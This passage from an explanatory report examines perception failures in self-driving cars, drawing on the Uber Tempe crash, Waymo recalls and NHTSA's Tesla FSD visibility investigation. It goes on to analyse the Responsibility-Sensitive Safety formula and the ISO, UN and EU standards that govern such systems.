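With Volvo's braking off, the human operator was the only fallback. She had looked down for about five of the last six seconds, and her phone was streaming a television programme. The system did not alert her when it began to hold back braking. Its only alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late even for an attentive operator who relied on it.

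Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking cannot prevent a collision. Fortune (2019) reports that, according to Uber, the revised system would have started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. This is the company's own claim about a crash it had already studied, so it is weak evidence about other situations.

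### A pole, a gate and a police officer

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had a milder crash in Phoenix on 21 May 2024. One of its cars, without passengers, was pulling over in an alley at low speed when it hit a wooden utility pole. Nobody was hurt. In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the company lists four conditions that together could cause such a collision:

- The pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the surface for driving.
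- The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

The perception system detected the pole but gave it too low a damage score. Damage scores are useful because a car should not brake hard for something like a drifting plastic bag. But the score is a judgement, like the cost maps discussed earlier, and the planner cannot check it against a measurement. A safety envelope would not have helped if it had excluded objects with low scores from the unsafe region.

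*The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a blog post, suggests that the car would probably have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble, and that pulling over exposed the fault. It also criticises the lack of an explanation for how the low score got through peer review, simulation and road tests. A test of the perception system alone could have counted the pole as correctly detected.

The recall covered 672 vehicles. Waymo had updated the software and the map in all of them by 6 June 2024.

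The second recall concerns 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes them to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to the system's response to the detection, so the cars may have misjudged the barriers or recognised them and reacted wrongly. A chain across a driveway is thin and could be hard to detect, but a closed gate is large, so the collisions may not all have had the same cause.

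The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, had cited seven of these collisions, and Waymo reported nine more. They took place between December 2022 and December 2024 and caused no injuries. The new software reached the whole fleet by 26 December 2024. The recall, filed in May 2025, covered 1,212 vehicles. Waymo states that the update made such collisions much less likely, but does not claim that it prevents them.

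AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) describes a crash on 8 May 2026. A police officer directing traffic by hand had signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then briefly blocked the car's view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

The car correctly detected the officer and followed his instruction, but stopped following it once he was out of view. In Tempe, the software similarly discarded information it had already measured. Waymo filed a recall in November 2026, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company finished the update on 6 November.

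A problem can persist after an update. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns cars that stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drove on too early. These cars had recognised that they should stop, so the fault was probably in the decision to proceed. The remedy was complete in November 2025, but most of the known incidents happened afterwards, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the remedy had worked.

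### Tesla's cameras in glare and dust

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla concerns vehicles that the perception system did not detect at all. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, and FSD now relies on cameras alone. Tesla also introduced a run-time monitor in mid-2021, which is meant to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver.

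NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes investigators reviewed, the visibility monitor did not detect the poor visibility or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Investigators learned of further crashes from Tesla's answers, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. The monitor therefore failed in the same conditions that hid the vehicle from the cameras.

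A monitor of this kind has to react to poor visibility without waiting to detect an obstacle. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour) towards a stationary vehicle. If the driver takes 2 seconds to respond to a warning and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the car travels 60 metres before braking and 64 metres while braking. The warning has to come at least 124 metres before the obstacle, which is about 4 seconds away at the car's initial speed. If glare limits detection to 80 metres, a warning triggered by the obstacle comes too late.

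Tesla began work on an improved monitor in June 2024. According to Tesla's analysis, the monitor might have affected three of the nine crashes. The true number of crashes may be higher. Tesla told the investigators that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying all of them.

In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation, covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. Investigators are also examining six more recent incidents that may be related. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the analysis as ongoing after another crash in October 2026. NHTSA therefore has a concern about the updated monitor but has not yet found it defective.

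### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known published safety envelope for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS sets rules for keeping a safe distance, merging, giving way and driving where the view is limited. The paper shows that if every road user follows the rules, none of them causes a collision.

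The rule for following another car extends the stopping-distance calculation to a moving obstacle. It assumes that the car in front may brake as hard as it can. The car behind may still be accelerating during its response time and then brakes at a more moderate rate. The minimum safe distance is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

where vᵣ is the speed of the rear car, v_f the speed of the front car, ρ the response time of the rear car and a its highest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least b, and the front car brakes at no more than B. If the formula gives a negative number, the safe distance is zero.

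Suppose both cars drive at 20 metres per second. Let ρ be 0.5 seconds, and let a, b and B be 3, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The rear car travels 10.4 metres during its response time and reaches 21.5 metres per second. It then needs 57.8 metres to stop, while the front car needs 25. The safe distance is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres. If the gap falls below this, the rear car must respond by braking.

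The rule assumes that the rear car knows the gap and both speeds, and that the braking rates are correct for the road. In the next table, one input changes at a time.

| Situation | Distance from the formula |
|---|---|
| All inputs correct | 43 m |
| Front car's speed overestimated by 2 m/s | 38 m |
| Front car is stationary | 68 m |
| Rear car can only brake at 3 m/s² on a wet road | 62 m |
| Front car not detected | No distance required |

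An error of 2 metres per second in the estimated speed makes the safe distance calculated by RSS 5 metres too short. Adding a margin for bounded errors can correct this, but it doesn't help when perception misses the car in front, as in the Tesla crashes, because RSS then doesn't calculate a distance to that car.

RSS would also have had too little information in Tempe. For objects beside the car's path, it uses their sideways position and speed, but Uber's software had no speed for the pedestrian after each change in her classification. With an assumed speed of zero, RSS would not have identified her as a hazard until she was close to the car's lane.

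Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues address perception errors separately, sorting them by their effect on the decision, much as Chakraborty and Bansal do for aircraft. In a safety-critical miss, the car estimates that a dangerous situation is safe. A safety-critical ghost is the reverse and can lead to unnecessary braking. An error in the colour of a parked car is neither, so they disregard it.

They then propose using several perception systems, based on different sensors or methods, and having the car follow the majority. If each of three systems makes a dangerous error in one hour out of 100,000 and the errors are independent, the probability that two of them are wrong in the same hour is about 3 in 10 billion. Each system can then be tested separately over hundreds of thousands of hours, whereas confirming such a low rate directly would take billions of hours.

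This argument depends heavily on the systems' errors being independent. If only one dangerous error in a hundred has a cause that affects two systems at once, such as thick fog, the joint error rate rises to about 1 in 10 million hours, roughly 300 times the rate for independent errors. The calculation allows for some dependence, but joint failures are so rare that measuring how much there is requires much of the data that redundancy was supposed to make unnecessary.

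Critics have also questioned the other inputs. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), Koopman, Osyk and Weast argue that braking ability varies with the road surface, the slope and the vehicle's condition. A car that always assumed the worst values would keep such large gaps that it could hardly drive in traffic. They suggest dividing the operating conditions into many narrow sets, each with its own assumptions. The car's perception system must then also recognise which set applies, for example whether the road ahead is wet.

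*PURSS* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2020) extends RSS to account for uncertain perception. The perception system reports a set of possible situations instead of a single one, and the car chooses an action that RSS permits in all of them. Like the inverse perception contracts described earlier, this works only if the true situation is in the set.

### What standards and regulations require

In the Tempe crash, no component broke and the software worked as designed. The main standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction is ISO 21448, published in 2022, which covers the "safety of the intended functionality". It complements ISO 26262, which deals with faults in electrical and electronic systems.

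Under ISO 21448, developers look for weaknesses in a system's specification or performance, and for conditions that turn them into hazards. A camera's sensitivity to glare is one such weakness, and a low sun ahead is a condition that triggers it. Developers classify driving scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or non-hazardous, and they have to show that the remaining risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable.

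ISO 21448 calls for tests of the sensors, the planning software and the complete vehicle. Tests of the complete vehicle can reveal how a perception error affects later images. The standard sets no limit on perception errors and leaves developers to choose and justify their own acceptance criteria. Compliance is voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires it.

**UN Regulation No. 157** is binding in countries that apply it. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads without constant supervision, at speeds of up to 130 kilometres per hour. One requirement concerns a car that cuts in from another lane. The automated car has to avoid a collision if the time to collision, when the other car enters the lane, is longer than

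v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the difference between the two speeds in metres per second. For a difference of 10 metres per second, the result is 1.18 seconds, so the automated car must cope with a gap of about 12 metres. The first term is the time it needs when braking at 6 metres per second squared. The remaining 0.35 seconds have to cover everything before that braking takes effect, including detection.

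Regulation No. 157 also requires the system to detect conditions that shorten the range of its sensors and to respond, for example by slowing down. Tesla's monitor apparently failed at this task, but the regulation doesn't apply to FSD, which requires constant supervision. The UN's vehicle forum scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving. New UN regulations come into force at least six months after countries receive notice of them, so this one could not apply before the end of the year.

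The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles such as robotaxis. Manufacturers must submit a safety case, pass an audit and tests, and report safety problems after approval. If they use simulation as evidence, they must show it is credible. The regulation mentions one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative target. That figure covers all causes, so it doesn't show how much of the risk comes from perception.

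The United States has no comparable federal approval process for automated driving. NHTSA mainly collects crash reports, investigates possible defects and oversees recalls. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require companies to submit safety self-assessments, which were then voluntary, before testing on public roads.

None of these rules explicitly requires developers to measure perception errors along the paths those errors cause the vehicle to take and to show how often they lead to a collision. Track tests under the UN and EU rules run in closed loop, since the real vehicle drives on its own perception. But they cover a limited number of scenarios, and a vehicle can pass them all without revealing an error that occurs only under an unusual combination of conditions, such as the pole, missing map edge and pullover in Waymo's case.

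The closest request for such evidence came after the Tesla crashes, in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2 July 2026). The regulator asks how far FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how much time passes between the view first becoming obscured, the monitor detecting this, the driver being alerted and the system disengaging, and whether the car brakes or steers in the meantime. With these figures, investigators could calculate how far a car travels on unreliable perception before anyone takes over.
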